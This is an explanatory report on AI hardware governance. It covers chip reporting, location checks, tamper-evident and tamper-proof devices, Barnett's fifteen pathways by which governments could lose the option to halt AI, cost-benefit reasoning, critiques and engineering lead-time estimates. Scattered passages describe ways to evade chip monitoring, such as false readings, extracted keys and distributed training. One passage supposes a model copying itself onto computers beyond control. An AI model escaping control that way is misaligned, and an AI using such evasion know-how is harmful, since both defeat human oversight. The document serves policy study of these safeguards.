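# How much time remains to put AI hardware governance in place

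## What hardware governance is, and what it means for the window to close

AI hardware governance, or compute governance, means overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. Governments can track those chips, restrict who can have them, or check what they compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed much more, up to an international halt on training more capable systems. Many of them give a deadline for putting their proposals in place, because the conditions that make chips easy to oversee today may not last.

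### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, and it usually sits in a data centre among thousands of others. The computing power it supplies is called compute, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations).

To train a model, a developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of data while chips adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to improve its predictions. Training the most capable models occupies thousands of linked chips for months and produces a file of weights. Running the model, called inference, means applying those finished weights to a user's question to produce an answer.

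According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, while running one copy takes only a few. But companies run so many copies at once that inference, the running of finished models, already used most AI compute by 2024, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports. Still, to monitor frontier training, a regulator has to watch only a modest number of very large buildings, whereas monitoring every use of a finished model would mean watching any room with a few chips in it. Much of the disagreement about deadlines comes from this difference.

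### Why chips are easier to govern than the alternatives

A government that wanted to control AI could in principle target data, algorithms, researchers or trained models instead of compute. Sastry and colleagues compared these targets on four properties and rated compute high on all four.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
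| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' own judgements, but they have concrete reasons for them. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 chips from the 2023 generation draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. In contrast, anyone can use a published algorithm, even while others are using it. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

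Compute is quantifiable, so regulators can do calculations with it that they can't do with talent. For example, Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the first in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

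The supply chain for advanced AI chips was concentrated in 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced chips, and it depended on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, could build.

The ratings somewhat overstate how well compute lends itself to governance. Finding a data centre does not reveal which model it is training, or whether it is training one at all, and an owner can put the building underground or inside another industrial site. More seriously, controlling chips only helps govern capabilities that take many chips to produce. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that detectability and excludability both weaken as algorithmic efficiency improves, because a given capability then requires less computation. They argue that how much this matters depends on whether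 one cares about relative or absolute capability. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models will come from the few organisations with the most chips, even as any fixed level of capability gets cheaper for everyone else.

### The tools, from easiest to hardest

Reporting by cloud providers needs no new hardware. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing. A reporting rule requires those companies, or the developers, to tell a regulator when a customer uses more than a set amount of computation for training, called the training compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, showed that such duties are administratively workable, though nobody tested them against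 a customer determined to cheat. Such a customer could split one training run among several providers so that each piece stays below the threshold. Cloud records also omit chips that a company owns outright.

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only if a relay near the server can answer in the chip's place. This is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on, verifies or limits how the chip is used. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security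 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists country-level location checks among the few such mechanisms ready for immediate use.

Tamper-evident devices retain traces of interference for inspectors to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-evident power meters and bandwidth monitors that technicians could fit to existing machines. These would provide evidence that their readings are genuine and that no one has tampered with them, but they could not reveal the content of a computation. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. A state's laboratory can open and rewire a single chip, but doing so to thousands makes no economic sense, and inspectors could later find the damage. He worries more about a backdoor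 inserted during design or manufacturing, since it would reach every chip in the production run.

Tamper-proof devices would have to resist interference even by an owner with a state's resources. The best-known proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is a secure processor in a sealed enclosure. The processor checks an AI chip's work against agreed rules. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Some of the components exist in commercial chips, but CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates of how long it will take before hardware could verify an agreement between states range from two years to never.

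### Window, lead time and margin

Whether any of these tools would arrive in time depends on the lead time and the window. The lead time is the time from the decision to build a governance regime until the regime works. The window is the period during which a working regime could still do its job. If both are measured from the day of the decision, the margin is the window minus the lead time, and a negative margin means the regime arrives too late.

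Suppose a government decides today that every new AI chip must carry a tamper-evident meter, and engineers need two years to design it. When the first metered chips ship, none of the installed stock, meaning all AI chips in use, has a meter. If the stock then doubles every year and nobody retires old chips, unmetered chips make up half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the regime works once seven eighths of the stock has meters, the lead time is 2 + 3 = 5 years. An eight-year window leaves a margin of three years, during which the regime is useful, while a four-year window gives a margin of minus one year, meaning the window closes a year before the regime works.

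If the government waits a year before deciding, it loses a year of margin, because the window still closes at the same time and the engineering still takes two years. Doing research in advance is the main way to recover that year. Legislation and negotiation also add to the lead time if engineers wait for the law, but they add little if the engineering proceeds alongside them.

In the example, the unmetered eighth contains every chip that existed when the meters first shipped, four times as many as existed on the day of the decision. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that even if all new chips comply, those already in circulation will keep operating outside any hardware regime for a substantial transition period. Whether an eighth is acceptable depends on what the regime is for. Barnett warns that even a small share of untracked chips can be enough, in absolute numbers, for a large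 secret training run. Devices that attach to existing chips would shorten the wait.

### Four goals with four different windows

Stopping chip smuggling requires the least from hardware governance. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Regular location checks could have exposed the move. The regime is also worth having even if some shipments get through, since each one it intercepts is a gain. The window for stopping smuggling stays open as long as the chips worth smuggling come from companies that the exporting government can compel.

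Domestic reporting of large training runs relies on a state's authority over companies on its own territory and on records that mostly exist already. The argument about relative capability favours the regulator here, because a rule meant to show the government what the leading developers are doing can stay useful through a good deal of algorithmic progress, provided someone keeps the threshold up to date. The rule still has gaps. For example, a developer can train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Oversight of models in use has a narrower reach. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it applies mainly to the big commercial providers and is less effective for consumer hardware and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

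A verified agreement between the United States and China is a different kind of problem, because each side must convince a rival that expects to be cheated. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), each government has to confirm that the other has described its declared AI work accurately, that this work follows the rules, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites doesn't protect against a secret one.

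The proposed scheme uses six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical ones will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and it would still work if a few hundred chips were unaccounted for. Its window therefore stays open as long as the activities that worry both governments need thousands of chips and neither government can hide that many.

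A halt to frontier training is the most demanding goal. In Barnett's version, states ban training above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters into monitored data centres. They also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less compute, all under international verification. Existing models could keep running as long as they are not dangerous. This goal tolerates less failure than the others. One successful training run outside the regime may defeat it, because the resulting weights can be copied like any other file and run on a handful of chips. The halt also depends on some of the least mature tools. In Ansari's assessment, domestic regulators can work with what is already deployable, while treaty verification needs mechanisms that are still in early research.

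### What could close the window

Barnett groups the dangers to a halt under several headings, most of which bear on the other goals as well:

- AI chips disperse among so many owners and places that governments cannot find enough of them.
- Training a dangerous model comes to need so few chips that it escapes notice.
- Advanced chip production spreads to many more companies and countries.
- Somebody trains a dangerous model, after which control has to extend to everyone who could run it.
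- Politics turns against restraint, at home or between the major powers.

The same event can end one regime and barely affect another. If China began making all the AI chips it wanted, controls on smuggling would lose most of their purpose, while an American reporting rule would work as before. If a developer somewhere trained a dangerous model, a halt designed to prevent that would have failed, but customs officers would still have reason to look for smuggled chips.

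A claim that "the window is short" therefore means little until its author says what goal the window is for. For Ansari, the window is the period when so few firms make advanced chips that governments can require them to build the mechanisms in. For Barnett, it is the period when governments could still stop further AI development if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. A single training run could close the second window next year, even if chip manufacturing stays as concentrated as it is now for another decade.

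## The argument that governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented *The Closing Window* in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In the paper, he asks whether governments that later wanted to halt AI development would still be able to, and what could happen in the meantime to prevent them. He doesn't argue that they should halt it now.

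His employer, MIRI, has a firmer view. According to its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper by its governance team, the only course without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then, probably, to use it. People who don't share that view can still take Barnett's question seriously, since an option is worth something to anyone who might one day want it. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes the passage with hostile commentary.

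### What the option consists of

To test whether restraint would still be feasible, Barnett uses the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he co-wrote with Scher, Abecassis and others. This is the halt described earlier, with its compute threshold, monitored data centres and tracking of new chips. It would still allow training that uses little compute or is limited to narrow, safe fields. Inspectors would therefore have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, ideally without seeing everything a company does.

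The deadline depends a lot on what the regime has to prevent. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop a model that would, or if somebody could modify it into either. The definition therefore includes a model that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research. Such a model may well arrive before one that could, say, design a weapon, so this broad definition brings the deadline forward. Barnett assumes that today's models fall outside the definition, which is why his regime lets people keep using them. If one of them met it, the regime would have to control use as well as training from its first day.

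Governments that only want to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same equipment, because they too would have to see what chips are doing and be confident that rivals are complying. A government that accepted less assurance, for instance by relying on liability law, would need much less equipment.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett lists fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, in four groups. He also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

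| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training threshold | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of a dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models | | |
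| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Distributed training means spreading one training run over many separate clusters, each of which might be too small for anyone to monitor.

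The five losses in the second column all involve information. Governments cannot recall a more efficient training method once researchers have published it, or model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Chips, in contrast, are physical objects that a determined state could in principle find and collect, and a government that refuses inspectors one year can admit them the next. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. He rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He thinks hiding chips in secret facilities would be easier to undo, given enough political will.

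Governments themselves create some of the pathways. A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity. It might also refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres, and then its rivals couldn't rule out a secret programme even if none existed. Other pathways are commercial and slow. The more that firms, armies and private individuals depend on AI, and the more investors stake on its continued progress, the more a halt would hurt the politicians who imposed it.

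### Why training is the place to stop

Training a model takes many more chips than running a copy, so a government has far less to monitor if it prevents training than if it controls use. Barnett adds that governments can't return to prevention once any of them has failed at it. If a dangerous model exists, they have to control its use, and deleting it doesn't remove that need.

The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training produces many copies of the weights, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its state at intervals. Even a perfect log of those copies could not rule out that somebody had extracted the weights by a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. So a government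 that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

From then on, inspectors would have to monitor how the developer used its chips and watch for theft of the weights, though a theft might already have happened. If the weights got out, every cluster able to run them would need monitoring, however small. If the model could also find computers and copy itself onto them, governments might be left with measures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores both, and he thinks even these might fail.

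The contrast between training and use is somewhat less sharp than this suggests, as Barnett partly concedes. A few chips can run one copy of a model. If the danger comes from thousands of copies doing research together, or from one copy computing for a very long time, causing it would still take a large cluster, which the regime would already be monitoring. Someone with stolen weights and eight chips could use the model as an assistant but couldn't run a laboratory's worth of copies, though they could keep the weights until they got more chips.

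### One chain, step by step

Barnett also marks which pathways may cause others. One sequence of causes runs from a technical fault to a permanent loss:

1. An operator finds a way to make monitored chips report falsely. Engineers may be able to repair the flaw, so Barnett rates this as reversible.
2. Other governments stop trusting the monitoring and refuse to go on with international verification. Mere suspicion of cheating could be enough. This too is reversible.
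3. Without inspections, no state can confirm that its rivals are keeping to the limits on AI research, and the limits fail. This is difficult to reverse.
4. Researchers find methods that train a given model with less compute. Nobody can withdraw these methods, and every compute threshold is now too high.
5. Somebody uses them to train a dangerous model below the threshold, on a cluster that no inspector visits.
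6. The weights leak, or the developer publishes them.

The first two events are reversible only until the fourth step. Governments that restored trust before then would have lost some time, but if they restored it afterwards, they would be verifying compliance with a threshold that no longer protected them. For the early steps, Barnett suggests that states that no longer trust the monitors could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips are receiving no power. These states would then also lose the use of existing models, which the regime was designed to preserve.

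Some routes are shorter. False readings could directly hide a forbidden training run, and by Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen pathways may lead directly to a dangerous model. The chain can also reinforce itself, because a model that does AI research makes limits on human researchers less effective, which leads to further efficiency gains.

Barnett gives no probabilities for any of this. If each of the five links in the chain had an even chance of following from the one before, a monitoring failure would lead to a leaked model by this route about 3% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, the figure would be 59%. The table is useful for designing safeguards because it shows how the option could disappear, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

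### From an invisible threshold to early action

Barnett argues that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals, because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to tell before training a model what it will be able to do, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous development on its own.

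The conclusion also depends on the premises that early action would be a small burden and that the point of no return still lies ahead. Barnett says that his proposals would impose a relatively small burden today. But if nobody can identify the point of no return, nobody can be sure that the world hasn't already passed it, in which case the preparations would achieve nothing.

A simple rule from decision theory makes the premises explicit. Let *p* be the chance that governments will later want restraint, *q* the chance that they would by then have lost the option if they had not prepared, *e* the chance that preparation saves it in such a case, *V* the value of having it, and *c* the cost of preparing. Without preparation, governments that want the option find it available with probability 1 − *q*. With preparation the probability is 1 − *q* + *q* × *e*. Preparation therefore adds *q* × *e*,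 which matters only if somebody wants restraint, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *e* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *e* is 30%, so their product is 3%. Suppose also that the option, if wanted, is worth $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output, and that preparation costs $30 billion. The expected gain is then $300 billion, ten times the cost. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

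| Case | p | q | e | Expected gain | Cost | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 30% | $300 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| Option probably survives anyway | 20% | 10% | 30% | $60 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| Preparation seldom works | 20% | 50% | 5% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| Restraint almost certainly never wanted | 0.1% | 50% | 30% | $1.5 billion | $30 billion | No |
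| Preparation is expensive | 20% | 50% | 30% | $300 billion | $400 billion | No |

Since *p*, *q*, *e* and *V* multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the expected gain tenfold. The result depends most on whichever input people disagree about most, which for cheap measures is usually *p*. With the other figures as above, preparation is worth its cost if *p* exceeds 2%. MIRI would put *p* far above that, and someone who thinks dangerous AI is a fantasy would put it far below, so they could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about chips.

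The value *V* is also less certain than it looks, because restraint delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that civilisation runs perhaps a 0.1% yearly risk of destroying itself by means other than AI. On these figures, even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only people now alive, the cut would have to be about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first years of a pause would easily reduce the risk by that much, but that later decades might not. A restraint that nobody could lift would therefore be worth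 much less than one that governments could apply and lift as the evidence changed.

### When V is enormous

Many people who worry about AI would put *V* far above $10 trillion, since they think human survival is at stake. *Radical Optionality*, by the lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026), follows this reasoning and argues that if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of improving the arrival of the most important invention in history, the expected benefit justifies the cost a thousand times over. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to spend almost without limit on preparation.

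This settles the question of money too easily, because a large enough *V* justifies almost any expense. The serious objection is then that preparation might also raise the chance of a harm as large as *V*, such as a permanent dictatorship. With the starting figures, preparation saves the option in 3% of cases, so it would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of dictatorship by one percentage point, but not if it raised it by four. At these stakes, applying the rule means comparing two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

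Winter and Bullock partly avoid the problem by choosing mild measures. They propose reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better hiring and government testing of models, but nothing that would track chips. They estimate that a reporting rule drafted under the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy, so people who reject Barnett's eventual remedy can still want the government to be ready to regulate.

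Barnett's list goes further. He wants new chips to prove their location in order to function, fewer direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, and export controls that keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. The export controls are certainly costly. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review against American policy on China, puts the damage from existing controls at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing a calculation, and points to China's retaliatory limits on rare earths. Washington imposed those controls mostly to compete with China, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as a cost of keeping the option to restrain AI. The essay also argues, more importantly for this question, that the controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety with the one government whose agreement is indispensable. If so, they lower *e* while raising *c*. Barnett recommends diplomacy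 with China as well, but he doesn't say how a government should choose when diplomacy and export controls conflict.

### Mistakes that last

Early action can commit a government to a bad design. Winter and Bullock point to the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which became mostly obsolete almost immediately because people began copying music on personal computers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another to correct the $100 million threshold.

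One proposed remedy is to let an agency define which models a law covers, so that it can revise the definition quickly, and to write rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. This works less well for hardware, because a badly designed meter stays in a chip until the owner replaces the chip. Designers could put the parts that may need to change in software, but that would give attackers another way in.

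However, chips made without a governance mechanism also stay in use for years, so waiting causes lock-in too. The lock-in objection is a weak argument against research, since a laboratory can try five designs for a meter and discard four. It applies mainly to mandates, and among Barnett's proposals mainly to compulsory location checks in the next generation of chips.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

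A government that can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model can learn much else about its citizens' computing. Barnett's regime would go beyond chips. He suggests enforcing the limits on research by tracking the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. Internet providers might look for suspicious patterns of data transfer to catch distributed training. Requiring proof of a chip's location before it will run also gives power to whoever decides which proofs to accept.

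The Internet Governance Project compares the security agencies' growing interest in AI with the American government's treatment of encryption. The government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s, then spent decades trying to keep it from civilians so that it could continue to eavesdrop. Carlsmith favours building the means to restrain AI, but concentrated power is one of his main worries about international restraint. Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers off their list because of this danger. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which, in their view, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

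They reply that governments can choose measures that improve public safety without equally improving the means of oppression, and can put elected bodies in charge of them. That is a fair defence of testing models and protecting whistleblowers. It doesn't cover the monitoring of researchers and networks, which Barnett doesn't ask for now but his regime might require once governments used the option. Most of the threat to civil liberties therefore belongs in *V*, where it lowers the option's value, and a smaller part belongs in *c*. Anyone who thinks a halt would need a police state should discount the option heavily, however small *c* is.

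### Whether a window was ever open

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the question of how long governments have left to restrain AI. *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that "AI" is a loose label for applications of ordinary computing, which run on what he calls the digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. He traces machine learning back to the early decades of computing and says that every problem people now blame on AI had already appeared with the internet. He compares five proposals for governing AI with the parts of this ecosystem and concludes that they amount to "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

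In Mueller's view, no window is closing, because governments never had the kind of control they are said to be about to lose. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces fears of an all-powerful AI to three connected fallacies, which makes *p* in the rule very small. He thinks no one could enforce a pause on a large state that refused it, which makes *e* close to zero, and the worldwide surveillance needed to try would make *c* enormous.

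Mueller's description fits AI applications in general much better than it fits frontier training. A spam filter can run on any computer, and nobody could supervise all the computers that might run one. But frontier training still needs large clusters, which a regulator can monitor without monitoring everyone's laptop. Barnett's regime depends entirely on this difference, which holds even if Mueller is right about computing in general.

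Technical progress might take away governments' option to restrain AI. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods that need much less communication between chips, so that developers can train one model across several sites or on hardware contributed by volunteers. They expect this to make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls would remain relevant. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the danger that a developer could arrange its hardware specifically to avoid registration. Barnett's countermeasures include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and, if that fails, reducing their maximum size. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under supervision. If the limits fell far enough, governing AI would mean controlling computing in general, which Mueller,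 unlike Barnett, says it already does.

His doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. He argues that each state would have a strong incentive to break an agreement because leading in AI brings military and commercial advantages. Carlsmith replies with an example of two countries. Each expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Winning may not be worth that added risk, in which case each country wants to hold back as long as the other does.

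The example works only if both governments believe something like those numbers. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless. Each government must also know what the other is doing, so verification is worth developing if the rest of the reasoning holds. The Internet Governance Project doubts that verification is the main obstacle. When it tried to promote a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks, it found that people could work out what the body should do, and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it.

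### Waiting, and the missing date

A government that waits a year to see whether restraint looks more necessary will learn more and may save the whole cost of preparing, but Barnett argues that the decisive information may come too late. Winter and Bullock add that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably miss the period when a measured response would have been enough.

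Who is right depends on how fast the option is disappearing. Under the starting figures, if there is an even chance of learning in the coming year that preparation is unnecessary, waiting saves an expected $15 billion, half of the $30 billion cost. But each percentage point of risk that the option disappears during that year adds an expected cost of 1% × *p* × *e* × *V*, or $6 billion. Waiting is therefore better only if the yearly risk of losing the option is below 2.5%.

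Barnett supplies no such rate, which makes his claim hard to refute. His advice to act early would have sounded as reasonable in 2020 as in 2026, and it will sound as reasonable in 2032 unless something unmistakable happens first. The Internet Governance Project observes that humans are still around three years after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. This is weak evidence against Barnett, since he doesn't predict a catastrophe by any particular date, but it's fair to ask what would count as evidence. The National University of Singapore published a similar complaint that Anthropic's call for a pause option doesn't specify what safety research must achieve before development could resume.

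Barnett names trends that people can check: the spread of chips, advances in distributed training, the automation of AI research and the growing abilities of models. If chips stayed in a few large data centres and small clusters remained useless for serious training, his case would weaken, but he doesn't say at what point he would abandon it.

Theory can support his claim that the loss would be permanent, because nobody can recall leaked weights or a published training method, whether they get out in 2027 or 2047. But theory can't establish when governments would lose the option. Estimating whether the yearly chance is 1% or 20% requires measuring how fast training gets cheaper, where the chips go and what the next models can do.

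## Engineering estimates of how long the mechanisms take to build and install

The lead time is the easier half of the margin to estimate because it depends mostly on engineering and manufacturing. Estimates published since 2024 range from under a year to about eight years. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about which attackers a device must withstand and how much of the installed hardware must have the device before the regime counts as working.

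### Eighteen months to four years

Later writers have relied on the estimate in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposes a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip runs approved, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). It could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module would stop the chip from running if the firmware were out of date or a required licence had lapsed.

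Apple already uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS thought moderate effort would probably fill the remaining gaps in what the chips can do. Securing the chips against an owner with physical access is harder, and CNAS estimated that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of technical work.

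This estimate covers only development time, and it assumes that the companies that sell AI chips do most of the work themselves. Outside laboratories could help with tamper-proof enclosures, for instance, but someone has to build the module into a commercial chip.

CNAS says that developing and deploying its mechanisms could take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. It suggests that governments start before the final version is ready, with firmware updates that add a simple licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for shipments to places where diversion is likely. Only this stage could plausibly be finished within months. Tamper-evident devices would follow, for sites that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that fewer visits are needed.

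### The same mechanism against a smuggler and against a state

Estimates for location verification depend heavily on the assumed attacker. CNAS considers country-level checks ready for immediate use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) estimates that the same technique will take two to four years.

The difference is mostly about the chip's private key, a secret number stored inside it. The chip signs each reply with the key, which proves that this particular chip answered. Anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer from the permitted country while the chip ran somewhere else. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that its protection would withstand the most capable states, since the chip doesn't appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing.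 A smuggler with 2,400 chips and a shell company would have to extract a key from each chip without a state's laboratories. If governments need better-protected chips, Scher and Thiergart add at least two years, partly for testing and for convincing each side that the other hasn't inserted a backdoor.

They have in mind a government that might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. Against such an opponent, they want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long. Their estimates for individual measures are these:

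| Measure | Time until ready |
|---|---|
| Registry of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centres | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips, using seals, packaging or cameras | 1–5 years |
| Timed location checks | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure beside an existing chip, for location checks | 1–2 years, plus about 1 year to produce and fit |
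| Comparable security built into the AI chip itself | Perhaps 3–5 years |

The quickest measures need no new technology, but they require a government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for missing technology. They assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, "under a year" is only an estimate of how soon inspectors could start if governments admitted them.

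One of their favoured methods requires relatively little access. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer text queries, which take up little bandwidth, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run, because chips in such a run constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Operators could set this up with minor changes to existing network equipment, and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras, without seeing anyone's code. The limits might block permitted work such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them. But inspectors could use this method to constrain a state without waiting for a new chip.

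### FlexHEGs and the time needed to trust them

The secure processor in the table is a narrow form of the flexHEG. Scher and Thiergart expect it sooner than a redesigned AI chip because it can be much slower than the chip it guards. Slow processors are simpler to design and check, and manufacturers can produce many of them quickly. The secure processor also doesn't have to wait for the next generation of AI chips.

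*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the British government research funding agency ARIA, is less specific. It says that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a flexHEG is feasible, though early ones may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check.

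The two estimates are compatible because they concern different tasks. To verify a location, a processor only has to sign a reply. To verify a training run, thousands of processors must record what they did over several months, then combine the records into a single claim, such as that training used less than an agreed number of operations. They must do this without revealing the model or the data. A processor that could report its location in 2029 might need several more years of software development before it could support a limit on training.

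Petrie and colleagues outline a gradual rollout. The first versions could use a custom network card to supervise a whole server, protected by little more than locks, seals, sensors and cameras. If a sensor detected an intruder, the server would erase its memory and could also delete the code it needs to start up. Governments might then require such servers in a few sensitive data centres, which would reveal design flaws before anyone relied on the servers for a treaty.

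For a treaty, each government would also have to trust hardware that a rival may have designed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the designers share their documents and source code, and that experts from the other side question each decision. Laboratories would take sample components apart to check that they match the documents. Even then, no international inspector would have monitored the factories that made the first chips, so Petrie and colleagues would use those chips only until an international body developed a replacement. They don't estimate how long any of these steps would take. The steps would add to the development time in CNAS's estimate, and two governments that distrust each other could easily spend longer on them than the engineers spent on the device.

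If flexHEGs take too long to build and install, Petrie and colleagues propose relying on inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage instead. They also think flexHEGs could prove unnecessary if the main powers trust each other enough to accept less secure checks.

### What is ready now

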